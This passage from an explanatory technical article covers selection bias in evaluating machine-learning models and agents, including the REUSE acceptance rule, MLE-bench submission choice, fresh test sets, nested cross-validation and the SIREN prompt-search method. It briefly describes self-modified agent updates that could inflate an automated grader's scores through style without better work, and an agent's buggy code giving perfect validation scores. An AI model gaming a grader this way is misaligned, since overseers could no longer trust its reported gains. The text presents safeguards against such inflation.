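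The table shows results for five of the eight rules. The gain is the average real improvement over the starting system, in percentage points, and the overstatement is how much larger that improvement appears on the evaluation set.

| Rule | Gain, $n$ = 2,000 | False acceptances | Overstatement | Gain, $n$ = 10,000 | False acceptances | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of round | 7.04 | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 0.43 | 7.19 | 71 of 426 (16.7%) | 0.15 |
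| Elite | 6.72 | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 0.47 | 6.85 | 59 of 410 (14.4%) | 0.16 |
| 5% test | 6.45 | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 0.31 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 (1.2%) | 0.10 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 0.21 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 0.05 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 | 0.06 |

False acceptances did little damage to the final system. Best of round accepted a useless or harmful change about one time in five at the smaller size, yet its final gain matched REUSE's. The worst change it accepted lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later improvements made up for such losses. REUSE is therefore more useful when each accepted change matters individually, for example because it is expensive to deploy or hard to undo.

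The evaluation set also exaggerated gains only slightly, by less than half a point for best of round, which made up to 1,600 comparisons on 2,000 examples. By contrast, the majority vote from 1,600 random submissions would gain about 19 points on 2,000 yes-or-no labels. The small overstatement fits the finding that agents' winning strategies are usually simple enough to describe in a few words.

The Bonferroni rule accepted no false improvements, even though it does not correct for adaptive dependence and the language model had access to the evaluation scores. Correcting for the number of comparisons was enough here, so the experiment does not show that adaptive dependence caused any of the false acceptances. Only REUSE, however, has a proof that covers adaptive proposals.

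The much larger gain of REUSE over Bonferroni with 2,000 examples probably comes from how it uses the development data. REUSE tests a candidate only after that candidate has done clearly better on the 20,000 development examples. In a separate set of ten runs, it tested an average of only 4.3 candidates per run. Sun and colleagues also tried a variant that tests one candidate in every round. It accepted an average of 1.0 changes per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than the 1.3 and 6.5 that Bonferroni accepted. A Bonferroni rule with the same screening might therefore do about as well as REUSE.

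The test on the evaluation set matters more when the development data are weak. In ten runs with 500 development examples and a looser screen, REUSE accepted 47 changes, all real improvements, and rejected all nine submitted candidates that did not help. A version that accepted every submitted candidate accepted six that did not help, although its final systems were about as good as REUSE's.

REUSE can also guarantee a minimum total gain. With 2,000 examples, adding up the lower bounds for the accepted changes guarantees an average of only 0.92 points. Comparing the final system directly with the starting one guarantees 3.10 points, because it needs one margin of error instead of one for every change. With 10,000 examples, the guarantees rise to 2.67 and 5.33 points.

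All this evidence comes from one dataset and a search over the settings of simple classifiers. Several of the competing rules are modeled on the search methods of agents that rewrite their own code, but no agent rewrote its code in this experiment. Sun and colleagues name coding agents and further training of language models as the next cases to try.

### How agents choose their final submissions

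Research on agents has studied the choice of a final submission more than the decision to accept each change. Much of it uses the 75 competitions in *MLE-bench*, which awards medals according to where an agent would have placed among the human entrants. *MLE-bench* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions when given one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted. To reach the higher figure with a single submission, an agent would have to pick a medal-winning attempt whenever it had one among its eight.

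In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents for up to 24 hours on each of 22 MLE-bench competitions. The agents searched in different ways, but all used cross-validation scores to guide the search and submitted the program that scored best. The researchers then calculated how many medals the agents would have won by submitting the program with the best test score instead. The medal rate would have been 9 to 11.6 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the best agent won medals in less than half of its attempts.

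This gap is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve. From one search, let $v$ be the program with the best validation score, $o$ the one with the best test score, and $b$ the one with the best population performance. Then

$$E\left[\hat{A}(f_o) - \hat{A}(f_v)\right] \;\ge\; E\left[A(f_b) - A(f_v)\right]$$

because $o$ has at least as high a test score as $b$, and neither $b$ nor $v$ depends on the test set. The right-hand side is the most that a better choice could gain on new data. The left-hand side also includes luck, since $o$ is the highest scorer on the test set. The same limit applies to medals, because no choice from the same programs can win more of them than choosing by test score. But some of the 9 to 11.6 points would be out of reach even for a perfect judge of population performance.

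Toledo and colleagues also let the agents use test scores throughout the search, which raised the medal rate by 9.4 to 16.6 points. Using test scores only to choose the final program produced the full gain for agents with more exploratory search methods, and more than 60% of it for agents that always tried to improve the current best program. Good programs were often near the top of the validation ranking. If the agents could have submitted their top three programs by validation score and counted the best result, they would have gained about 10 points.

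During AIDE's search, validation scores kept rising while test performance levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, many of whom were also on the earlier team, later concluded that most of it came from noisy evaluation. In the earlier set-up, agents wrote their own validation code and could split the data differently for each program. A program could therefore rank first because of an easy split or a bug. In one case, an agent's faulty code produced a perfect validation score whatever the split.

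Scoring all programs on the same examples removes much of this noise. Suppose two programs each have 90% accuracy and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. On the same 1,000 validation examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.67 percentage points. If each program has its own set of 1,000 examples, the shared errors no longer cancel, and the standard deviation doubles to 1.34 points.

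For their own agent, Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final program. A separate process calculated the scores, and the agent never saw the labels for either 10% portion. They tested the agent on 30 competitions and measured its percentile rank, the share of human entries it would have beaten. With these safeguards, the average rank rose from 71.8% after 24 hours to 76.0% after 72 hours. Without them, it stayed at about 56%. The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly smaller than the differences in its results table.

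This comparison combines the effects of fixed splits, hidden labels and independent scoring. A better test for adaptive overfitting is whether choosing the final program by its score on the examples that guided the search still yields a good one. This worked almost as well as choosing by score on the 10% that the search had never used, and test performance kept improving either way. The agent still finished about four percentile points below where it would have been if the final program had been chosen by test score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting may yet become a problem when agents have more computing power.

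Newer results also suggest that consistent scoring matters. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared several ways for an agent to use 24 hours on MLE-bench tasks. When the agent started afresh for each attempt, the submission with the best validation score was 6.8 percentile points behind the one with the best test score. When it worked in one long session, the gap was 1.9 points, probably because it kept using the same validation code.

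More attempts do not help much if the agent cannot tell which is best. In a test on 14 tasks, running three parallel sessions raised the rank of the submission with the highest test score from 69.3% to 71.8%. The rank of the submission chosen by validation score rose only from 66.5% to 67.8%, well within the margin of error. When the sessions could also message each other, the rank of the chosen submission fell to 58.9%, although the best one was still at 68.6%.

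These gaps are informative only if the agents never see test scores. According to *Pro² Agent* (2026), the official MLE-bench leaderboard leaves out submissions that used feedback from the test set.

### Testing each change on fresh data

REUSE must withhold scores because it reuses the same examples. If every candidate is tested on new examples, developers can show the search program all the results after each test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes such a procedure. The developers freeze a candidate, draw a fresh sample, and compare the candidate with the current agent on the same tasks. They adopt the candidate only if a lower bound on its improvement exceeds a margin fixed in advance. Because no candidate depends on the sample that tests it, a union bound has to cover only the series of candidates, not every possible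 history behind them.

Using fresh tasks for each test requires more data. Suppose developers have 2,000 tasks for four tests, want an overall error rate of 5%, and expect two versions to differ on 10% of tasks. If they give each sign test its own 500 tasks, a change needs a lead of about 3.6 points to pass. If they instead use REUSE to run every test on all 2,000 tasks, with one candidate per test, the fourth test needs a lead of about 2.8 points, even if the first three changes were accepted. Four fresh sets of 2,000 would reduce the lead needed to 1.7 points but require 8,000 tasks.

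Lonkar's procedure would need even more data because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use information about how often the two versions agree. Confirming a two-point lead in a single test at the 5% level takes about 15,000 tasks with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with about 700 with the sign test in this example.

Lonkar's procedure also guards against two problems that REUSE does not address. First, an update may improve the main score while damaging another ability, and small losses allowed at each update could add up to a large one. Lonkar therefore compares protected abilities with those of a fixed earlier version and limits the total loss. Second, an update may change the agent's style in a way that raises an automated grader's scores without improving the work. To detect this, developers check the grader against a more trusted procedure on a separate sample for each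 candidate. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but did not try the procedure on a real agent.

Developers can also test an improved agent on different tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) scored self-modified versions of AIDE on four benchmarks that were not used to select them, including MLE-bench and a weather-forecasting benchmark. Such a test can show whether an improvement carries over to other work. If it does not, the agent may have overfit to the original benchmark, or the improvement may be real but limited to that kind of task.

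## Fresh test sets and honest reporting after selection

The procedure that Lonkar proposes tests each change to an agent on tasks that played no part in designing it. This is the simplest remedy for selection bias, and it works for any choice among models:

1. Before starting, divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets, and put the test set away.
2. Train any number of models and compare them on the validation set as often as needed.
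3. Choose one model and freeze everything that affects its answers, including its prompt and any decision threshold.
4. Score that model on the test set once, and report the result even if it is disappointing.

### Why the final score needs no correction

Let $V$ stand for the training data, the validation data and every random choice the team made, and let $f_w$ be the model it chose. Once $V$ is fixed, so is $f_w$. The test examples are independent of $V$, so

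$$E\left[\hat{A}_{\text{test}}(f_w) \mid V\right] = A(f_w)$$

and Hoeffding's inequality applies just as it does to a model chosen in advance. The number of models does not appear in the formula. The team may have compared ten models or a million, and may have used each validation score to design the next model. Overfitting to the validation set can lead to a worse choice, but the test score will then be lower too.

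In the earlier example of 100 models whose accuracies are spread around 90%, the winner averages 93.5% on 1,000 validation examples. On a fresh test set it would average 91.8%, its true accuracy.

Examples reserved for a final test cannot help choose the model. Suppose a team has 2,000 examples left after training. If it uses them all for selection, the selected model's true accuracy averages 92.1%, but its reported score averages 93.0%. If it keeps half of them for a final test, the true accuracy falls to 91.8%, and the reported score is correct on average. Holding out the test set therefore lowers true accuracy by about 0.3 points and removes a 0.9-point overestimate.

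The guarantee covers only one model. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a researcher who tests a model, thinks of a better one, and realises that there is no test set left for it. The researcher has already seen a score on the old examples, and that test set was sized to give a reliable result for one model, not several. Selection can also inflate scores after testing. If teams publish only when their test score beats a rival's, the published scores will be too high on average, even if each team used its test set only once.

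### How many test examples a comparison needs

For a single model of accuracy $A$, the usual 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. At 90% accuracy this is 1.9 points with 1,000 examples.

Developers usually want to know which of two models is better, and they can find out more precisely by scoring both on the same examples. Give each example a value of 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy, $\Delta$. If exactly one model is right on a share $p$ of examples, the 95% margin for the difference is

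$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

When the two models agree on most examples, $p$ is small and so is the margin. An unusually hard set of examples lowers both scores by similar amounts, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

The table compares two models of about 90% accuracy that disagree in this sense on 5% of examples. The last column gives the real difference that a paired test at the 5% level would detect four times out of five.

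| Test examples | Margin for one model | Margin for the difference, separate test sets | Margin for the difference, same test set | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.83 points | 1.2 points | 0.62 points | 0.89 points |
| 10,000 | 0.59 points | 0.83 points | 0.44 points | 0.63 points |

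Pairing helps as much here as using 3.6 times as many examples. The values in the last column are larger than the margin because a real difference equal to the margin would reach significance only about half the time. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this calculation before running an evaluation, to check that it has enough examples to answer the question.

The formulas assume that the examples are independent, which is often false for language-model benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this using real results from Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Teams that ignore the grouping may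 therefore greatly overestimate the effective size of their test set.

Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Developers can reduce this noise without new questions by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains.

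### Replacing a test set after use

A team that expects to develop several models needs more than one test set. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests keeping several and turning each into a validation set after a round of testing. The team freezes its current model, scores it on an unused test set, reports the result, and then uses that set to develop the next model. If each test set has 1,000 examples, the validation set grows by 1,000 each round, which makes later choices more reliable.

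Using a fresh test set for each round requires a lot of labelling. Estimating the accuracy of a 90% model to within one point takes about 3,500 examples, so five rounds take about 17,500. If the team randomly splits one batch of data into these sets, they all represent the same population. But the team has to decide at the start how many rounds to allow, and the method fails if the team keeps quoting old scores for models that it later adjusted on the same examples.

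Benchmark organisers can instead collect new examples at intervals. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) describes a benchmark for search engines with one development set and separate test queries from 2019 and 2020. It advises researchers to try all their ideas on the development queries and to score only the final system on the two test sets. It warns that scoring many variants on the test queries can lead to overfitting and false positives.

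New examples may be harder than the old ones or come from a different population, as the ImageNet replication showed, so a lower score does not prove that the old score was inflated. The best safeguard is to score the older models again on the new examples. These models predate the new examples, so their new scores are also free of selection, and the comparison is paired.

Replacing the test set often also makes models harder to compare unless someone rescores the older ones. When two models are scored on different years' sets, their scores differ partly because of chance and the difficulty of the sets, as well as the models' quality. Yadav and Bottou argue that keeping one test set makes absolute scores less accurate but helps researchers choose between models in the long run, because every model is scored on the same examples. They consider a shift in the data far more dangerous than overusing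 a test set that represents the population well.

### Test sets held by an outside body

Developers are less likely to reuse a test set if they do not have it. An outside body can keep the examples, receive a frozen model or its answers, and calculate and publish the score. Some questions in the reasoning benchmark GIM, for example, are private. Keeping questions private also makes them less likely to end up in training data.

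The body has to pay for the evaluations. Developers cannot study their models' mistakes, and they have to trust that the body scores every entry in the same way. If the body has to run the model itself, a company must either hand over the model or give access to it, and a company that only gives access may see the questions.

Developers can still reuse a secret test set by adapting to its scores or privately testing several versions. The body running the test therefore has to limit the number of scored attempts, keep a second set for the final ranking as Kaggle does, or restrict feedback by adding noise to the scores or withholding them.

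A record of each use of a test set helps outsiders check that the test was fresh. For tests of self-modifying agents, Lonkar recommends logging which candidate was tested, on which examples, with which version of the scoring program, and whether the developers' system received any result. If the developers use the result to modify the candidate, the modified version needs to be tested on new examples.

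### Nested cross-validation when data are scarce

Many datasets are too small to divide into training, validation and test sets. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that more than half of the most popular fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples. If a dataset has 500 examples and a fifth are used for testing, the test set has 100 examples, and the margin of error at 90% accuracy is 5.9 percentage points.

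Nested cross-validation, which removed almost all the selection bias in the early cancer studies, uses every example for testing without letting any example help to choose the model it tests:

1. Divide the data into several parts, called outer folds.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the remaining data into inner folds.
3. Run the whole selection procedure by cross-validation on the inner folds. This includes choosing features and hyperparameters.
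4. Train the winning configuration on all the data outside the outer fold, and score it on that fold.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each outer fold, and average the scores.

A current example is TabArena, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data. *Position* (2026) describes it as a living benchmark, meant to avoid the problem of static benchmarks, which aren't updated when flaws are found or new models appear. According to *TabArena* (2025), it has 51 datasets, eight inner folds, 9 or 30 outer splits depending on the dataset, and up to 200 configurations per model.

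The main drawback is computing time. With 200 configurations, eight inner folds and nine outer splits, one method needs 14,400 training runs on a single dataset, compared with 200 for an ordinary validation set. With 30 outer splits, it needs 48,000. *TabPrep* (2026) used TabArena with only three outer folds, which still meant training 24 models for each configuration. This much training is feasible for small models but not for large language models.

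Nested cross-validation fails if any choice draws on data from outside the inner loop. *TabPrep*, which creates new input features from existing ones, does so separately within each inner fold, without using that fold's validation data. On another collection of datasets, TALENT, *GIST* (2026) used one selected configuration in all five outer folds, and states that this is not nested cross-validation. If any test examples helped to select such a configuration, the scores could be too high. Researchers can also overfit by changing their method in response to the outer scores and rerunning the whole nested procedure.

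The result estimates the performance of a procedure, not of one trained model, because different outer folds may select different configurations. Eve and colleagues argue that this is the right measure for comparing learning methods. If all the tuning uses only the training part of each split, any harm from selecting a configuration that scored well by chance is part of the method's real performance, and the score should include it.

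The uncertainty is harder to calculate because the outer folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent. *Cross-validation* (2021) reports cases in which the usual intervals missed the true value two to three times as often as they should. It offers a correction, also called nested cross-validation, that calculates intervals rather than selecting models. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) notes that this correction requires repeating the entire cross-validation many times. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) gives intervals that become exact as the dataset grows, if the learning method is stable enough.

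Repeating the outer split at random can make the estimate more precise. Eve and colleagues found that 20 splits could reduce evaluation noise as much as a test set about 11 times larger, although a standard approximation suggests little gain after five splits when each test set holds a fifth of the data. The benefit varied widely between learning methods. In simulations, 200 splits reduced noise as much as having about 5 times as much test data for one method and 15 times as much for another. More splits do not remove selection bias, so the tuning still has to be repeated inside each split.

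### What to report when no fresh data exist

A team that has used all its examples for selection and cannot get more can still give readers enough information to judge the score. Readers need to know how many configurations the team tried, including discarded prompts, random seeds and saved versions of the same model. They also need to know which data the team used for each choice, what rule it applied, and whether early scores influenced later configurations.

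The scores of the losing configurations also help show whether the winner is really better. Suppose a team compares 100 models on 1,000 examples and reports that the best scored 92.4%, and that the scores had an average of 90.0% and a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Chance alone would produce that much spread among equally good models whose errors are independent, so the winner may be no better than the rest. If the standard deviation had been 1.4 points, about half of the variance would have come from real differences in quality. When models share errors, their scores vary less by chance, so the same spread would be stronger evidence of real differences.

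The team should also report how much the score varies when it retrains the chosen configuration with new seeds, although this does not correct the best run's score.

A confidence interval has to allow for the selection. The usual interval around 92.4% runs from 90.8% to 94.0%, and would miss the true accuracy if all the models were at 90%. For a team that gets no feedback between evaluations, *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) describes a simple correction, based on the union bound, that divides the permitted error probability by the number of models. With 100 models and 95% confidence, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.48, and the interval becomes 89.5% to 95.3%. Keeping the original width would take about three times as many examples.

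The corrected interval is still centred on a score that is too high on average, so readers should not treat its midpoint as the best estimate. The correction also assumes that the list of models was fixed in advance, so a team that used early scores to design later models should say that the interval's stated coverage is not guaranteed.

Many published evaluations lack basic figures. Miller suggests reporting the number of questions, the number of groups they come from, and a standard error next to every score. For comparisons, he also suggests reporting the paired difference, its interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several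 models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### SIREN and prompt search

Developers often improve a language model's results by searching for a better prompt instead of retraining the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to report the results of such a search, called SIREN. It works as follows:

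1. Run the search on one set of questions, then freeze a shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a separate pool of questions and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every prompt on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better prompts.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out half.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
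6. Calculate a confidence interval with a bootstrap, which gives the questions random weights many times and measures how much the result varies.

A question can affect the result both through the held-out scores and by changing the prompts' weights. The bootstrap accounts for both effects without repeating the search. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 questions, its 95% intervals contained the target 93.9% to 95.9% of the time.

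SIREN uses weights because picking a single winner makes the interval unreliable when two prompts are almost equally good. A tiny change in the scores can then change the winner, and the bootstrap's formula does not account for these jumps. In a simulation with two prompts, intervals based on picking the winner contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time, while intervals based on weights contained it at least 93.7% of the time.

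The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran two search methods, random search and the prompt-optimisation program DSPy, on 11 open-weight models with four computing budgets. They compared SIREN with the naive practice of reporting the winner's score on the whole pool. They also tried a repeated hold-out, which uses ten splits, picks a winner on the scoring half of each, scores it on the other half, and averages the results. The table shows each result's average distance from a common reference, in percentage points.

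| Questions and search method | Naive winner | Repeated hold-out | SIREN | Naive winner minus repeated hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 | 0.93 |

The naive scores were 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, but this gap does not measure how much selection inflated them. The reference is the expected result of SIREN's weighting rule, which gives better prompts only slightly more weight. A prompt with score $s_k$, between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional to $e^{s_k}$. If one prompt scores 40% and nine score 30%, the best prompt gets a weight of 10.9% and the others 9.9% each. The weighted average is 31.1%, so a team that correctly reported 40% for the best prompt would report a score almost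 nine points above the reference.

The repeated hold-out gives a better estimate of the real inflation. It has no selection bias, because it scores each winner on questions that were not used to choose it, yet its scores were also above the reference in every row. The naive scores were only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the hold-out scores. This gap probably overstates the inflation slightly, because the hold-out uses half as many questions to select a prompt and will sometimes select a worse one.

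Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with a target based on its own selection rule. The naive scores were then only 0.22 points too high on average, and SIREN's were 0.05 points too low. Both methods were right about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases, whereas against the common reference SIREN had been right in 167 and the naive winner in 109. But the comparison with each method's own target treats the observed scores as the prompts' true performance. It ignores any luck in the winner's score on these particular questions, so the 0.22 points probably underestimates how inflated the naive scores were.

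Simulations in which the true score is known show the inflation more clearly. With 500 questions and equally good prompts, the naive score was too high by 1.5 points for the best of 3 prompts and by 4.0 points for the best of 50. A system with 50 prompts outranked an equally good one with 3 prompts 94% of the time. In a similar simulation, ordinary 95% intervals around the best of 50 were wide enough but centred too high, so they contained the true score only 49.3% of the time.

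SIREN is most useful to a team that has unused questions but needs them both to choose among the last few prompts and to report a result. It cannot help if the search has already used every question in the benchmark. With its standard setting, the reported result is for a system that picks a prompt from the shortlist almost at random, which few teams would deploy. SIREN also allows a sharper weighting that nearly always picks the best prompt, but this makes the intervals less reliable when the leading prompts have similar scores.

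Its guarantee also covers only the shortlist from one completed search. To measure how well the whole search procedure works, a team would have to rerun it on different data, as nested cross-validation does. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 complete searches this way for one model on the law questions. The selected prompts averaged 32.4% on the outer test questions, and SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%. The figures are close, but they measure different things, and one model on one subject is too little evidence to treat them as interchangeable.
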